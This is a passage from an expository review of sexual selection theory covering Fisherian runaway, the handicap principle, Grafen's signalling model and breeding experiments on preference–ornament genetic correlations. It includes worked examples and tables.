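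Fry's figures show that 0.035 isn't negligible, but they don't show that direct selection is weak. A trait that selection pushes up in one century and down in the next has a low average rate of change over ten thousand years, even if selection was strong every year. The relevant quantity for a preference is the strength of direct selection on it in each generation, and Kirkpatrick and Barton noted that nobody had measured this for any preference.

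Other biologists had argued that indirect selection must be weaker because it acts through a chain of imperfect correlations. Mead and Arnold, for example, wrote that one weak link weakens the whole path from preference to ornament to fitness. Fry replied that direct benefits also depend on a chain, which the usual equations simply leave out. A female who chooses a male for his parental care has to find such a male, and his ornament has to predict his care. When Fry wrote out these steps, the ratio of indirect to direct selection came to

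(h_T r_TW / ρ_TS) √(G_W / V_S),

where V_S is the variation among males in what they do for their mates or young, and ρ_TS is how well the ornament predicts it. Where fathers feed the chicks, V_S may be large and direct selection stronger. On a lek, where males provide little except sperm, V_S may be so small that genetic benefits matter more.

Fry's argument also counts against sensory bias as a lasting explanation of harmful preferences. If the same genes affect how a female chooses food and mates, selection for better foraging can pull her mate preference away from its own optimum. But this pull stops once foraging reaches its optimum, unless the two traits are perfectly correlated. A biologist who explains a harmful preference this way would therefore have to show that selection for better foraging is still going on.

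None of this removes the difficulty for arbitrary ornaments. Fry agrees that Fisher's runaway is especially sensitive to the cost of searching.

### Do preferences themselves get stronger?

Kirkpatrick's model fixes how strongly a choosy female prefers ornamented males and lets only the number of choosy females change. Frame and Servedio (2012), in *The evolution of preference strength under sensory bias*, found that a gene for a stronger preference would spread extremely slowly in a uniform environment. Xu, Lerch and Servedio (2023), in *The Fisher process of sexual selection with the coevolution of preference strength*, examined the question more generally by adding a third gene to Kirkpatrick's model, which sets the strength of the preference. In their model, the preference does not directly reduce a female's fitness.

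A gene version that strengthens the preference becomes associated with the ornament, just as the preference does. As long as mutation keeps producing plain males, so that males still differ, stronger versions keep replacing weaker ones and the preference never reaches a final strength. But this happens very slowly. Even with weak starting preferences and a mutation rate of 1%, a version that more than doubles their strength takes thousands of generations to replace the existing one. Most replacements take tens of thousands of generations, and some take millions.

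In this model, a higher rate of mutation against the ornament can, paradoxically, preserve it. When the rate is low, nearly all males have the ornament, so the association between ornament and preference becomes weak. Mutation in the preference gene then gradually removes the choosy females, and the costly ornament disappears after them. When the rate is higher, enough plain males remain to sustain the association, and both ornament and preference persist.

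Xu and colleagues then simulated finite populations in which chance affects who mates and which genes the young inherit. Two versions of the strength gene started out equally common. One made choosy females three times as likely to accept an ornamented male as a plain one, and the other five times as likely. If only chance mattered, the stronger version would win half the time.

| Population size | Mutation rate of the ornament | Runs won by the stronger version |
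|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | 54% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 91% |

At mutation rates plausible for a single gene, drift outweighs selection for stronger preferences. Even at rates high enough to represent many genes, only fairly large populations would show a reliable trend.

Xu and colleagues modelled an ornament that varies by degree, using tail length as the example. Each female has a favourite length, and tolerance of other lengths can evolve. If natural selection favours an intermediate tail, preferences generally do not strengthen without limit. If natural selection always favours shorter tails, preferences can strengthen to an extreme or weaken until females mate at random.

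The same paper qualifies Lande's result. Lande treated the covariance between ornament and preference as a fixed number that could be any size. When Xu and colleagues calculated the covariance that mate choice produces, and kept the strength of preference constant, the line of equilibria was always stable under weak selection, so female choice in this version of the model cannot create enough covariance to start a runaway.

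### Escalation without a link between preference and ornament

If the inherited association is usually weak, large ornaments may need another explanation. Three proposals keep the idea of escalation but do not depend on that association.

A female's preference often depends on the males she has met, and *Runaway sexual selection without genetic correlations* (Bailey and Moore, 2012) models how this can cause runaway. In the field cricket *Teleogryllus oceanicus*, for example, females become choosier after hearing more attractive songs. In the model, Ψ is the amount by which a female's preference rises for each unit of ornament in the males around her. When ornaments evolve to be larger, the next generation of females meets showier males and becomes choosier, even if the genes for preference have not changed. Preference then changes by G_tp/G_t + Ψ for each unit of change in the ornament,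 and runaway occurs if this sum exceeds the slope of Lande's line. In the earlier flock the slope was 0.05, so a Ψ above 0.05 would cause runaway even with no genetic covariance.

Social learning could also start the process. If longer tails initially help males survive, tails lengthen and females who grow up among them become choosier. When Bailey and Moore added a cost of choosing and biased mutation, the equilibrium did not move, but a positive Ψ still made runaway more likely and widened the cycles. Ψ can also be negative, which makes runaway less likely. Estimates for different populations of the cricket range from about −0.6 to 0.4. Bailey and Moore knew of only three studies that had estimated Ψ in sexual selection, so it's unclear how often Ψ is large enough to promote runaway.

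Males can also escalate a display without any female choice. In the model of Moore, McGlothlin and Wolf (2021), in *Runaway evolution from male‐male competition*, each male has a signal, such as a horn, and a body size that determines how dangerous he is. A male fights harder when his rival's signal is smaller than his own and backs down when it is larger. A large signal therefore saves its owner from costly fights and helps him win access to females. If large-horned males are also genetically larger, body size evolves along with the signal. Rivals then become more dangerous, and it becomes even more valuable to intimidate them. Runaway occurs if

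(G_SB/G_SS) δ*c*_B > *c*_S.

G_SB/G_SS measures how well signal size predicts body size genetically, δ is how strongly males adjust their aggression to the difference in signals, *c*_B is the extra harm that larger opponents do, and *c*_S is the strength of natural selection against large signals. The signal runs away if the product of the first three exceeds *c*_S. In Moore and colleagues' example, δ is 0.4, *c*_B is 0.2 and *c*_S is 0.05. If G_SB/G_SS is 0.4, the product is 0.032 and the signal reaches an equilibrium. If G_SB/G_SS is 0.8, the product is 0.064 and the signal runs away.

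The condition has the same form as Lande's, but the signal has to be honest. If horn size did not predict body size, G_SB would be zero and there would be no runaway, so this process can make a display extravagant but not arbitrary. Moore and colleagues expect the necessary covariance to be common because the same genes often affect both body and weapon, whereas genetic reshuffling keeps breaking up the association between preference and ornament. Their model leaves out direct natural selection against large bodies, which would restrain body size and make runaway harder.

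In the third proposal, which Brett Holland and William Rice called chase-away selection in 1998, females evolve to resist the display. A male trait first exploits an existing sensory bias and induces females to mate at times that are bad for them, or more often than is good for them. Selection then favours females who respond less to the trait. Males need a stronger stimulus to get the same response, so the trait grows, and females evolve more resistance. Females of a species with a large ornament might therefore respond less to it than females of a related species whose males never evolved it.

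Mead and Arnold review models of this conflict in which females do best with an intermediate number of matings or an intermediate level of resistance. Depending on the assumptions, the male trait and female resistance may settle on a line of equilibria, escalate at a constant rate or cycle endlessly, even if resistance itself lowers a female's fitness. The characteristic evidence would be female fertility that rises and then falls with the number of mates. If fertility does not fall, extra matings do not harm females, and selection does not favor resistance to the display.

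## Signalling theory: when a costly display is honest

The runaway between rival males works only if males with large horns really are dangerous, so something must stop weak males from growing large horns too. Courtship has the same problem, since a sickly male would gain by faking the ornament females prefer in healthy males. A display is honest if a chooser can correctly infer the bearer's quality from it. Signalling theory is an attempt to explain what keeps displays honest when a signaller would benefit from lying.

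### Zahavi's test

The Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi thought that ornaments are honest signals of quality because they harm their bearers. *Mate Selection* (Zahavi 1975) begins with an objection to Fisher. Females judge males by voice, colour, movement and form together. If one of these became exaggerated and stopped indicating quality, a female who ignored it and relied on the others would get a better mate, so preferences for uninformative ornaments should die out.

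Zahavi proposed that an ornament is a test. A long train makes a peacock easier to see and catch, so a male who has one and is still alive must be good at surviving. A plain male may be just as good, but a female cannot tell. Zahavi admitted that she would do better with an equally good male who had no train, because her sons would not inherit the burden. She accepts that loss in return for certainty about her mate. He applied the idea to warblers that sing in the open, and to kittiwakes, which fight for nest sites in the centre of the colony while safe sites elsewhere stand empty. He offered these only as possible interpretations.

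Richard Dawkins objected that by this logic selection should favour males with only one leg and one eye. Other critics calculated whether a handicap would help females identify males with good genes. Suppose half of all newborn males have good genes and an 80% chance of surviving to breed, and the other half have poor genes and a 40% chance. If a handicap halves both chances, the survivors who carry it include two good males for every poor one. The ratio is the same among survivors without the handicap, so choosing a male who has it doesn't improve a female's chance of getting good genes.

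If the handicap instead lowers every handicapped male's survival by 30 percentage points, 50% of those with good genes survive and 10% of those without. Five out of six handicapped survivors then have good genes, compared with two out of three plain ones. But a chick gets only half its genes from its father, so its own chance of having the good genes rises by only about 8 percentage points, which improves its survival by about 3 points. Half the sons also inherit the handicap and lose 30 points, an average loss of 15 per son. Even if daughters never show the handicap, the choosy female loses more than she gains, unless her sons' extra matings make up the difference.

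John Maynard Smith, the British theorist who brought game theory into biology, raised this objection in 1976. Penn and Számadó list three early models of Zahavi's argument, including one by Maynard Smith, but none supported it. Andrew Pomiankowski later found that a handicap can spread once the preference is common enough, provided that the handicap's cost and the effect of good genes do not simply multiply, as in the second example.

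In a two-page reply to his critics in 1977, Zahavi suggested that males adjust their displays to their condition, and that a display of a given size harms a good male less than a poor one. Poor males therefore grow shorter tails, whereas in his 1975 argument poor males with long tails die.

### Grafen's condition

Grafen (1990) built a mathematical model of this kind of display in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*. Each male has a quality *q*, which females cannot see, and a display level *a*, which they can. Females infer a perceived quality *p* from *a*. A male's fitness, *w*, depends on all three. Grafen looked for an evolutionarily stable pair of rules, one for how much males of each quality display and one for how females interpret the display. A pair is stable if neither sex can do better by changing its own rule.

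Let *w*₁ be the change in a male's fitness if he displays slightly more while females' opinion of him stays the same, and *w*₂ the change if their opinion improves slightly while his display stays the same. The first is negative and the second positive. Grafen's condition is that

*w*₁/*w*₂ increases with *q*.

The ratio is negative, so it gets closer to zero as it increases. This means that an extra unit of display must reduce a low-quality male's fitness more, relative to the benefit of a better opinion from females, than it reduces a high-quality male's. Grafen proved that under this condition, with some technical assumptions, there is a stable pair of rules under which higher-quality males display more and females judge every male correctly.

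He also proved a converse. If males benefit from females' good opinion, and better males display more at a stable equilibrium, then the display must be honest, extra display must be costly, and the ratio condition must hold. Females would stop using an unreliable display, and if it is reliable, selection corrects their interpretation of it. A male would display more if he gained by it, so at equilibrium the cost of any further display must at least equal its benefit. Since worse males do not copy the greater display of better males, extra display must be relatively less costly for better males.

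In one of Grafen's examples, a male's chance of survival is *q* at the minimum display level of 1, and *q* to the power *a* at level *a*. If he survives, his number of mates is proportional to *p* to the power *r*, so a larger *r* means fussier females. The stable level of display is

*a* = 1 − *r* ln(ln *q* / ln *q*₀),

where *q*₀ is the quality of the worst male. With *r* = 3 and *q*₀ = 0.2, the results are:

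| Quality | Display level | Survival with this display |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 9% |
| 0.8 | 6.9 | 21% |

The best male survives only slightly better than the worst, and the middling male survives worse than both. A biologist who plotted survival against ornament size would find no simple trend, even though every male in this example signals honestly. Grafen warned against testing the theory by looking for a negative correlation between ornament size and survival.

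Each male must display enough that the male just below him in quality would lose by copying him, so the level of display also depends on the lowest male quality, *q*₀. If *q*₀ falls to 0.05, the male of quality 0.8 has to display at 8.8 instead of 6.9.

Grafen's second paper of 1990 added genetics and showed that honest signalling can support sexual selection without the Fisher process. But in that model a male's quality came from his environment, and choosy females benefited by having more young, so it could not settle Maynard Smith's question of whether good genes make up for the burden on sons. Grafen's first paper includes a version in which females do share the burden, because they seek a mate with high survival after the display has reduced it. Displays still evolved in that version, but at a lower level. According to Penn and Számadó, however, Georg Nöldeke and Larry Samuelson later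 built a fuller model of this case and found an honest equilibrium only if females did not share the burden, so Maynard Smith's objection still has some force.

Most biologists accepted Zahavi's theory before that question was settled. Maynard Smith apologised to him publicly at a Royal Society meeting, and Dawkins withdrew his criticism in the second edition of *The Selfish Gene*. Economists already had a nearly identical theory. In the 1970s, Michael Spence had argued that a degree can show employers which applicants are able, even if it makes nobody more productive, as long as less able people find it harder to obtain.

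### Who has to pay?

A small example shows why many theorists now disagree with Grafen's conclusion that honesty requires waste. Suppose females choose only males who display, and a chosen male gains 4 offspring. A strong male loses the equivalent of 2 offspring by displaying, and a weak male loses the equivalent of 6.

| | Strong male | Weak male |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from being chosen | 4 | 4 |
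| Cost of displaying | 2 | 6 |
| Net result of displaying | +2 | −2 |

Only strong males display, so females can trust the display. If a strong male lost no offspring by displaying, his net result would rise to +4, the weak male's would still be −2, and the display would be as honest as before. No male in this population would actually lose offspring by displaying, because the 6 that a weak male would lose if he cheated are enough to keep him from displaying.

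Cost to the displayer doesn't guarantee honesty either. If displaying costs every male 2, weak males also gain by displaying, and females learn nothing from the display because every male makes it. The cost to honest males at equilibrium is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty. Penn and Számadó credit this result to several theorists, including Peter Hurd in 1995, Thomas Getty in 1998, and Michael Lachmann, Számadó and Carl Bergstrom in 2001.

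This is consistent with Grafen's proof that extra display must be costly, because his proof concerns the next unit of display, while the critics are talking about the total. Suppose each extra centimetre of tail gains a male 1 offspring. A strong male can grow 8 cm at no cost and a weak male 4 cm, but each centimetre beyond that costs either of them 2 offspring. Strong males therefore stop at 8 cm and weak males at 4 cm. Their tails reveal their strength at no cost, although another centimetre would leave any of them with one fewer offspring. Penn and Számadó trace the positive total cost in Grafen's model to an additional assumption, that the worst males have no display costs. They accept that this may be realistic, but it does not follow from the logic of honest signalling.

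A signal can be honest even if producing it does not lower an animal's fitness, as long as bluffing is penalised in another way. In a 1985 model by Magnus Enquist, two animals compete for a resource, and each first gives one of two such signals. A weak animal that gives the signal of a strong one can scare off other weak animals, but it will also end up fighting strong ones. If the harm from those fights outweighs the benefit of bluffing, weak animals signal honestly.

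A display can be honest even if it costs weak males no more than strong ones. Suppose displaying costs both 3 offspring, but being chosen is worth 4 offspring to a strong male and only 2 to a weak one, perhaps because he cannot defend a nest. Again, only strong males display. Theorists have used the same reasoning for chicks that beg for food, since a meal is worth more to a hungry chick than to a full one. Early models predicted a single cost at which begging would be honest. *One problem, too many solutions* (Számadó, Czégel and Zachar, 2019) showed that this prediction holds only if the cost of begging does not depend on the chick's condition.

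Getty's criticism concerned how costs and benefits combine. Fitness is survival multiplied by mating success. Suppose displaying doubles a male's matings from one to two, but reduces survival from 80% to 60% for a strong male and from 20% to 5% for a weak one. The strong male loses 20 percentage points of survival and the weak male only 15, yet the display is honest because the strong male's expected matings rise from 0.8 to 1.2 while the weak male's fall from 0.2 to 0.1. This is a problem for Grafen's summary of the condition as "costlier for worse males", though Getty took it as a limit on the model itself. The condition in the model compares cost with benefit, and Grafen's own example multiplies survival by number of mates.

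Fromhage and Henshaw (2022), in *The balance model of honest sexual signaling*, go further and derive honesty from the multiplication of mating success and survival. Because the two multiply, neglecting either one greatly reduces fitness, so selection favours a rough balance between them. Suppose a male's fitness is the number of units of resources he puts into display times the number he puts into survival. A male with 10 units does best by splitting them equally, which gives 5 × 5 = 25. A male with 6 units does best with 3 × 3 = 9. If he matched the first male's display, he would have only 1 unit left for survival, which gives 5 × 1 = 5. The male in better condition therefore displays more because he has more to divide, and neither male wastes resources.

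### Is the handicap principle wrong, or only badly named?

Penn and Számadó think biologists should abandon the handicap principle. In their view, Zahavi proposed two incompatible hypotheses. Under the first, from 1975, signals evolve because they are harmful. Zahavi later claimed that a special "signal selection" favours waste, but did not explain how it works. Penn and Számadó also find his reasoning circular, since costly signals are supposed to evolve because they are reliable and to be reliable because they are costly. Under the second hypothesis, from 1977, males invest as efficiently as they can, and the display evolves despite its harm to survival. Penn and Számadó think Grafen vindicated this second hypothesis, but that it should not be called a handicap.

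The critics could quote Grafen himself, who wrote that the signal "is selected because it reduces the fitness of its bearer", though his next sentence explained that it reduces one part of fitness and that females' response more than makes up for this. The critics are right about the theory. For signals to stay honest, a weak male must lose more by cheating than he gains, but Grafen was wrong to conclude that honest males must therefore waste something.

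In most field studies of the handicap principle, according to Penn and Számadó, researchers have measured how much energy or other resources displays use and then argued about whether the amount was high enough, but no model specifies how high it should be.

Defenders can reply that the handicap principle, properly stated, never depended on waste. In *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*, Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018) consider traits that may have increased with quality for other reasons before anyone used them as signals. Such a trait, called a cue, can be informative from the start, so cost does not have to create the information. In their introduction, they describe the handicap principle as the idea that low-quality males would not ultimately benefit from faking an extravagant signal. That version is consistent with the example of the free display, but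 it differs so much from Zahavi's idea of a handicap as a test passed by survivors that keeping the name invites confusion.

*Handicap principle implies emergence of dimorphic ornaments* (Clifton, Braun and Abrams, 2018) builds on the principle with a model that assumes healthier males do best with larger ornaments and that males also gain from having ornaments larger than average. The simulated populations split into a large-ornamented and a small-ornamented group, even when all males were equally healthy. When health varied, ornament size still tracked it closely. Of 23 published data sets on ornament size, 13 gave some evidence of more than one group, and the evidence was stronger in seven. The model cannot test the handicap principle because it assumes that healthier males can support larger ornaments.

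The critics have since tried to replace the principle with a theory of trade-offs. A trade-off is the rate at which a male exchanges one part of fitness for another, such as survival for matings, and honesty depends on weak males getting a worse rate. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) and *A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2025) both defend this view. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) likewise attributes honesty to the potential cost of cheating. Számadó co-wrote all three papers, so they are not independent support for the theory, but Getty, Fromhage and Henshaw reached similar conclusions in other ways.

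### Signals that nobody can fake, and signals that some do

Some displays are honest because cheating is impossible. A small toad cannot croak as deeply as a large one, apparently because of its anatomy. Biologists call such a signal an index. A strategic signal is one that a weak animal could give but does not, because doing so would leave it worse off. The display in the earlier example is strategic, because the weak male could give it but would lose 6 offspring by doing so.

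Indices and strategic signals are hard to tell apart in practice. Red deer stags roar at each other before fighting, and one pair of researchers thought weak stags were physically unable to keep up. Others replied that a weak stag could roar as much but would suffer more for it. Both could be true, because the weak stag may suffer by becoming exhausted. Some theorists now treat indices and strategic signals as two ends of a continuum. Penn and Számadó want biologists to call a trait a putative index until someone has demonstrated the physical constraint.

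Honesty can also be partial. Suppose displaying reduces a weak male's offspring by 3 instead of 6, so that he would gain by cheating if females always accepted a display. If they accept it only three times in four, he gains an average of 3 offspring from cheating and breaks even, while a strong male, who loses 2 by displaying, still comes out 1 ahead. The population can then settle at a hybrid equilibrium, in which strong males always display and weak males occasionally do. Cheats are just common enough that females do equally well by accepting or refusing a displaying male. Females still learn something from the display, but less than they would from a fully honest one.

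Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, simulated fully honest and partly honest signalling in the Sir Philip Sidney game, in which one individual signals need and another decides whether to give up a resource. When both kinds were possible, partly honest signalling was far more likely to evolve. The game models begging, so the result may not apply to courtship, but it makes full honesty a doubtful starting assumption. Biologists have also reported dishonest signals in nature, for example in fiddler crabs.

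### Telling an honest ornament from an arbitrary one

The Fisher process and honest signalling lead to different expectations about who benefits from an ornament and how. For an ornament shaped by only one of them, the main differences are these:

| Question | Fisher process alone | Honest signalling |
|---|---|---|
| Does the ornament lower survival? | Usually | Often, but it need not |
| Does a larger ornament indicate a better male? | No | Yes, at least on average |
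| Would a weak male lose by growing a strong male's ornament? | No more than a strong male would | Yes, if signalling is fully honest |
| What does a choosy female gain? | More grandchildren through attractive sons, while the ornament is spreading | More young, or healthier ones |

Biologists cannot decide between the two explanations from an ornament's cost alone. In Kirkpatrick's model, the ornament was costly but gave females no information about a male's vigour. In the example of the 8 cm and 4 cm tails, females could judge exactly how strong each male was from an ornament that had no cost. Proof that a train is costly therefore shows only that something, presumably mating success, makes up for the cost.

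A link between ornament size and health is more informative. Penn and Számadó note that males with larger ornaments often survive better, which would be odd if the ornament cost every male the same and indicated nothing. But the link doesn't prove that females prefer the ornament for what it indicates. Growing an ornament takes food, so even one that spread by the Fisher process may depend on the male's condition. In that case, a female benefits from the information only if her young inherit his health or it makes him a better provider.

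The most direct test would be to create the dishonest signallers that selection normally prevents. An experimenter could lengthen the tails of weak and strong males by the same amount and measure how many matings each group gains and how much survival it loses. If signalling is honest, the weak males should lose more survival relative to the matings they gain. Few researchers have tried to measure this, and according to Penn and Számadó, nobody has yet produced unequivocal evidence for Grafen's model.

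## Breeding experiments on the link between preference and ornament

Biologists can test a prediction of the Fisher process by breeding animals and measuring their offspring. If mate choice links preference and ornament as Fisher supposed, the two should be genetically correlated, so a male bird with genes for a long tail should tend to have daughters who prefer long tails.

A genetic correlation is the genetic covariance divided by the product of the two traits' genetic standard deviations, so it lies between −1 and 1. In the earlier flock, the smaller covariance of 0.1 corresponds to a correlation of 0.25, and a runaway would need a correlation above 0.5.

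Real correlations are probably smaller. In the simulations of *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating*, mate choice usually produced a correlation below 0.2, mainly because females inspected too few males. A female with few males to choose from often has to accept one who doesn't match her preference, which weakens the association in her young. In the basic version of the model, the correlation never exceeded 0.2 if females inspected at most five males, or 0.4 if they inspected at most 20. Across the 20 species surveyed in the same paper, the median number of males inspected was 2.9. An experiment therefore has to be able to detect a small correlation.

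### Families of half-siblings

The standard method is to mate each of several males with two or more females, then measure the ornament in his sons and the preference in his daughters. Half-siblings with the same father have different mothers, so any resemblance between them should come from the father's genes and not from the food or care a mother provided. If the males whose sons have the longest tails also have the daughters with the strongest preference for long tails, ornament and preference are genetically correlated.

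In *Unraveling mate choice evolution through indirect genetic effects*, Han, Robledo-Ruiz and colleagues (2024) mated each of 35 male field crickets with two females, producing 66 families, and then ran 826 mating trials with the offspring. They found that attractiveness was heritable in both sexes. Genes for attractiveness in daughters were correlated with genes for large testes in sons, so a male who chose an attractive female might have sons who did better in sperm competition.

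Full siblings are easier to obtain, but their similarities are harder to interpret because they share a mother as well as a father. Fowler-Finn, Kilmer and colleagues (2015), in *Variation in signal–preference genetic correlations in Enchenopa treehoppers*, used full siblings to study two species of small plant-feeding insects whose males court by vibrating the plant stem. They split each brood between two plants to separate the effects of family and plant, and recorded the pitch of the sons' signals. They then played each daughter 19 artificial signals of different pitch and noted which one she answered most. The genetic correlation between the sons' pitch and the daughters' favourite pitch was weak or zero in both species.

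### Fewer than 20% of species, or 63% of studies?

Two reviews of such experiments seem to contradict each other. In *The dilemma of Fisherian sexual selection*, Greenfield, Alem and colleagues (2014) found significant positive correlations between preference and ornament in fewer than 20% of species, and an average correlation only slightly above zero. None of the thorough studies that covered several subgroups found a significant positive correlation. But soon afterwards, Kasey Fowler-Finn and Rafael Rodríguez reported that 63% of 43 studies detected a covariance between the two.

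One review counted species and the other counted studies, and populations of the same species often give different results. If two of three studies of a species detect a covariance, they add two successes to a count of studies, but may add none to a count of species if the combined estimate is not significant. Greenfield and colleagues also counted only positive correlations, and some experiments have found negative ones.

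Fowler-Finn and Rodríguez attributed the failures to a lack of genetic variation in the preference. According to Fowler-Finn and colleagues, about 90% of studies with medium or high variation detected a covariance, compared with none of those with little or no variation. The second figure is expected, since a preference that doesn't vary genetically can't be genetically correlated with anything. The contrast may also partly reflect how well researchers measured preference, because poor measurement hides both a preference's genetic variation and its correlation with the ornament.

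### Small samples and scrambled genes

Sharma, Wilson and Hosken (2016), in *Fisher's sons' effect in sexual selection*, argue that most experiments had too little statistical power, the probability of detecting a real effect. The treehopper study, for example, estimated its correlations from 15 families of one species and 13 of the other. With 15 families, a correlation has to exceed about 0.51 to be significant at the usual 5% level, even if the researchers know every family's genetic value exactly. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, they would need about 194 families, and more in practice because they have to estimate each family's genetic value from a few animals.

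Low power explains why so few correlations are significant, but it doesn't explain why the average correlation is so small. Random error makes some estimates too high and others too low, so pooling many studies should largely cancel it out. Greenfield and colleagues' small average is therefore evidence that the correlation is usually weak, unless something biases all the estimates downward.

Hosken and Wilson (2019), in *The problem of measuring trait-preference correlations without disrupting them*, pointed out that the usual half-sibling experiment weakens the correlation it is meant to measure. The researcher assigns females to males at random, which removes the mate choice that is supposed to create the correlation. Random mating halves the association between genes on different chromosomes in every generation. In the earlier example, 11 of the 32 chicks carried both the long tail and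 the choosy version of the taste gene, when 10 would have done so by chance. If these chicks grew up and mated at random, the expected number among 32 of their young would be 10.5. Keeping animals in the laboratory for several generations without free mate choice weakens the correlation further.

How much random pairing matters depends on why the correlation exists. It matters little if the genes for preference and ornament are close together on a chromosome and rarely separate, or if the same genes affect both traits (pleiotropy). Hosken and Wilson say they don't know how much of the correlation in real animals comes from mate choice. They recommend letting the animals choose their own mates and working out the family relationships afterwards, or founding each laboratory line from a single wild female. The treehopper study had avoided random pairing by using families from wild females that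 had mated before capture. It still found little or no correlation, but with so few families this is weak evidence.

### Selecting on one trait and watching the other

A second method is to breed only from males with extreme ornaments and see whether female preference changes too. By Lande's equations, breeding for tails 4 cm longer in the flock with the smaller covariance should raise the preference by 0.1, or half a genetic standard deviation.

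The classic experiment, published by Gerald Wilkinson and Paul Reillo in 1994, used a Malaysian stalk-eyed fly, whose eyes sit at the ends of long stalks. Females normally prefer males with long stalks. Wilkinson and Reillo bred some lines from the males with the longest stalks for their body size and others from the males with the shortest, but picked the females at random. After 13 generations, they let females choose between long-stalked and short-stalked males. Females from the long-stalked and unselected lines preferred long stalks, while females from the short-stalked lines preferred short ones. Because the experimenters had not selected females for their preferences, the result suggests that the preference changed through its genetic link with the stalks.

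The cause of this link is less clear. If females mate at random with the selected males, an association created only by earlier mate choice will halve each generation. Under constant selection, the total change in preference would then be at most about twice the change in the first generation. A large change after 13 generations is easier to explain if some genes affect both traits, or if females kept choosing among the males in their own line. Preferences can also change by chance in lines with few breeding males.

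Gosden, Reddiex and Chenoweth (2018), in *Artificial selection reveals sex differences in the genetic basis of sexual attractiveness*, selected fruit flies for attractive pheromones for ten generations. This raised the mating success of males but not of females, although both sexes choose their mates. The experiment doesn't show whether preference evolves with the pheromones.

Researchers can also change how much mate choice takes place and let the populations evolve. In another fruit fly, *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, Snook, Crudgington and colleagues found that male song diverged between lines with enforced monogamy and lines in which females could mate with several males (*Experimental manipulation of sexual selection and the evolution of courtship song*). *Evolution of divergent female mating preference in response to experimental sexual selection* reports that female preferences for song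 also diverged. But the treatments also changed the conditions under which females mated, so selection could have acted on preference and song separately, without a genetic correlation between them.

### Roff's crickets

Roff (2025), in *The evolution of preferred male traits, female preference and the G matrix*, compared lines in which females chose their mates with lines in which they did not. He began with wild sand crickets from Florida, a species whose females favour males that call for longer. In each test, he placed a female in one of three buckets connected by a T-shaped tube and a male in each of the other two. The female could hear the males but not see them. From the third generation on, motion detectors counted her visits to each male. In the choice lines, Roff mated her to the male she had visited most. In the random lines, he mated her to a randomly picked male from another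 cage. He kept two lines of each kind, tested 50 females per line in each generation, and took the same number of offspring from every pair so that more fertile females did not contribute more.

Roff predicted that males in the choice lines would evolve to call for longer. In every generation from the third to the eleventh, the males that females visited most called for longer than the others, averaging 0.23 standard deviations above the mean for all the males on offer. About 29% of the variation in calling time was heritable. Selection on calling time alone should therefore have raised it by about a quarter of a standard deviation in eight generations, but it did not rise at all. Six of the 13 other song components changed differently in the choice and random lines. Volume, for instance, rose in the choice lines relative to the random ones.

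Roff attributed the lack of a noticeable change in calling time to indirect selection, which he calculated from the G matrix, a table of the genetic variances and covariances of all 14 song components. In his simulations, direct selection on calling time raised it by 0.18 standard deviations in eight generations, but selection on other parts of the song lowered it by 0.11. The net rise of 0.07 was too small to notice.

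But the published figures don't support this explanation well. Females also favoured louder males and males with a faster chirp rate, and both traits have a strong positive genetic correlation with calling time. Selection on them should therefore have lengthened calling time. Putting the published averages for all 14 components into Roff's formula gives an indirect effect of about +0.16, not −0.11. The reason for the discrepancy is unclear. It is doubtful that genetic correlations cancelled the effect of selection here, although they can do so.

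Females may also seem to prefer longer calling only because it makes a male easier to find. Only one of the two males was calling 89% of the time, and earlier work on this species suggests that females don't approach silent males. A male who calls twice as long would therefore be easier to find, whatever the female prefers. In the 104 tests where both males called for about the same time, Roff found that females responded to the structure of the song, especially the chirp rate.

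By generation 11, female preferences for the three most influential traits were weaker in the random lines. The table shows the strength of each preference as the slope of a line relating a male's share of the female's visits to his share of the trait. A slope of zero would mean that females ignored the trait.

| Male trait | Choice lines | Random lines |
|---|---|---|
| Calling time | 0.134 | 0.083 |
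| Volume | 0.156 | 0.081 |
| Chirp rate | 0.352 | 0.157 |

This agrees with Fisher's theory, since attractive sons had no advantage in the random lines. The comparison doesn't show whether the preference declined in the random lines or grew stronger in the choice lines.

The experiment also tested where the genetic correlation comes from. Ten rounds of random mating should reduce an association between genes on different chromosomes to about a thousandth of its original strength, so the correlations in the random lines should have been close to zero, but they were no lower than in the choice lines. Roff concludes that pleiotropy contributes to them. That would matter for the theory, because such a correlation does not depend on continued mate choice and could be larger than mate choice alone would produce. But the evidence is weak. Only two of the 14 correlations differed significantly from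 zero, even though Roff measured song in more than 2,700 males from 455 families, a far larger sample than most.

### Are the sons of choosy females more attractive?

A female's choosiness, meaning how much her response differs from one male to another, can also be genetically correlated with male attractiveness. If the correlation is positive, selection for attractive males will make females choosier. Ratterman, Rosenthal and colleagues (2013) found a positive correlation in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, in *Genetic Variation and Covariation in Male Attractiveness and Female Mating Preferences*. But *Hemiclonal analysis of interacting phenotypes in male and female Drosophila melanogaster* reports a strong negative correlation of −0.84 in the same species, meaning that lines with more attractive males tended to have less choosy females. That estimate comes from only 12 lines, but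 a correlation so far from zero is unlikely to be due to chance. The two studies may disagree because they used different populations or different measures of choosiness. Either way, the sign of the correlation in one laboratory population is a poor guide to its sign in the species as a whole.

Biologists can study what a choosy female gains through her young without measuring preference. The Fisher process requires attractive fathers to have attractive sons. If females choose good genes, attractive fathers should also have young that survive or reproduce better. *Meta-analysis suggests choosy females get sexy sons more than "good genes"* (Prokop, Michalczyk and colleagues, 2012) combined 90 studies of 55 species to test both predictions. Male attractiveness was heritable. It showed no genetic association with life-history traits, the ones most directly tied to fitness, but a positive one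 with physiological traits such as immune function and condition.

Prokop and colleagues conclude that the results support the Fisher process and are equivocal about good genes. The support for the Fisher process is weaker than it sounds, because a female who chooses a male with good genes also has attractive sons if the ornament is heritable. The finding about life-history traits is more useful, since only good-genes theory predicts that they are associated with attractiveness. Still, survival and fertility depend heavily on luck and surroundings, so a weak genetic association would be hard to detect. The association between attractiveness and both immune function and condition suggests that ornaments often carry some information about health.

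### Why these experiments cannot reveal a past runaway

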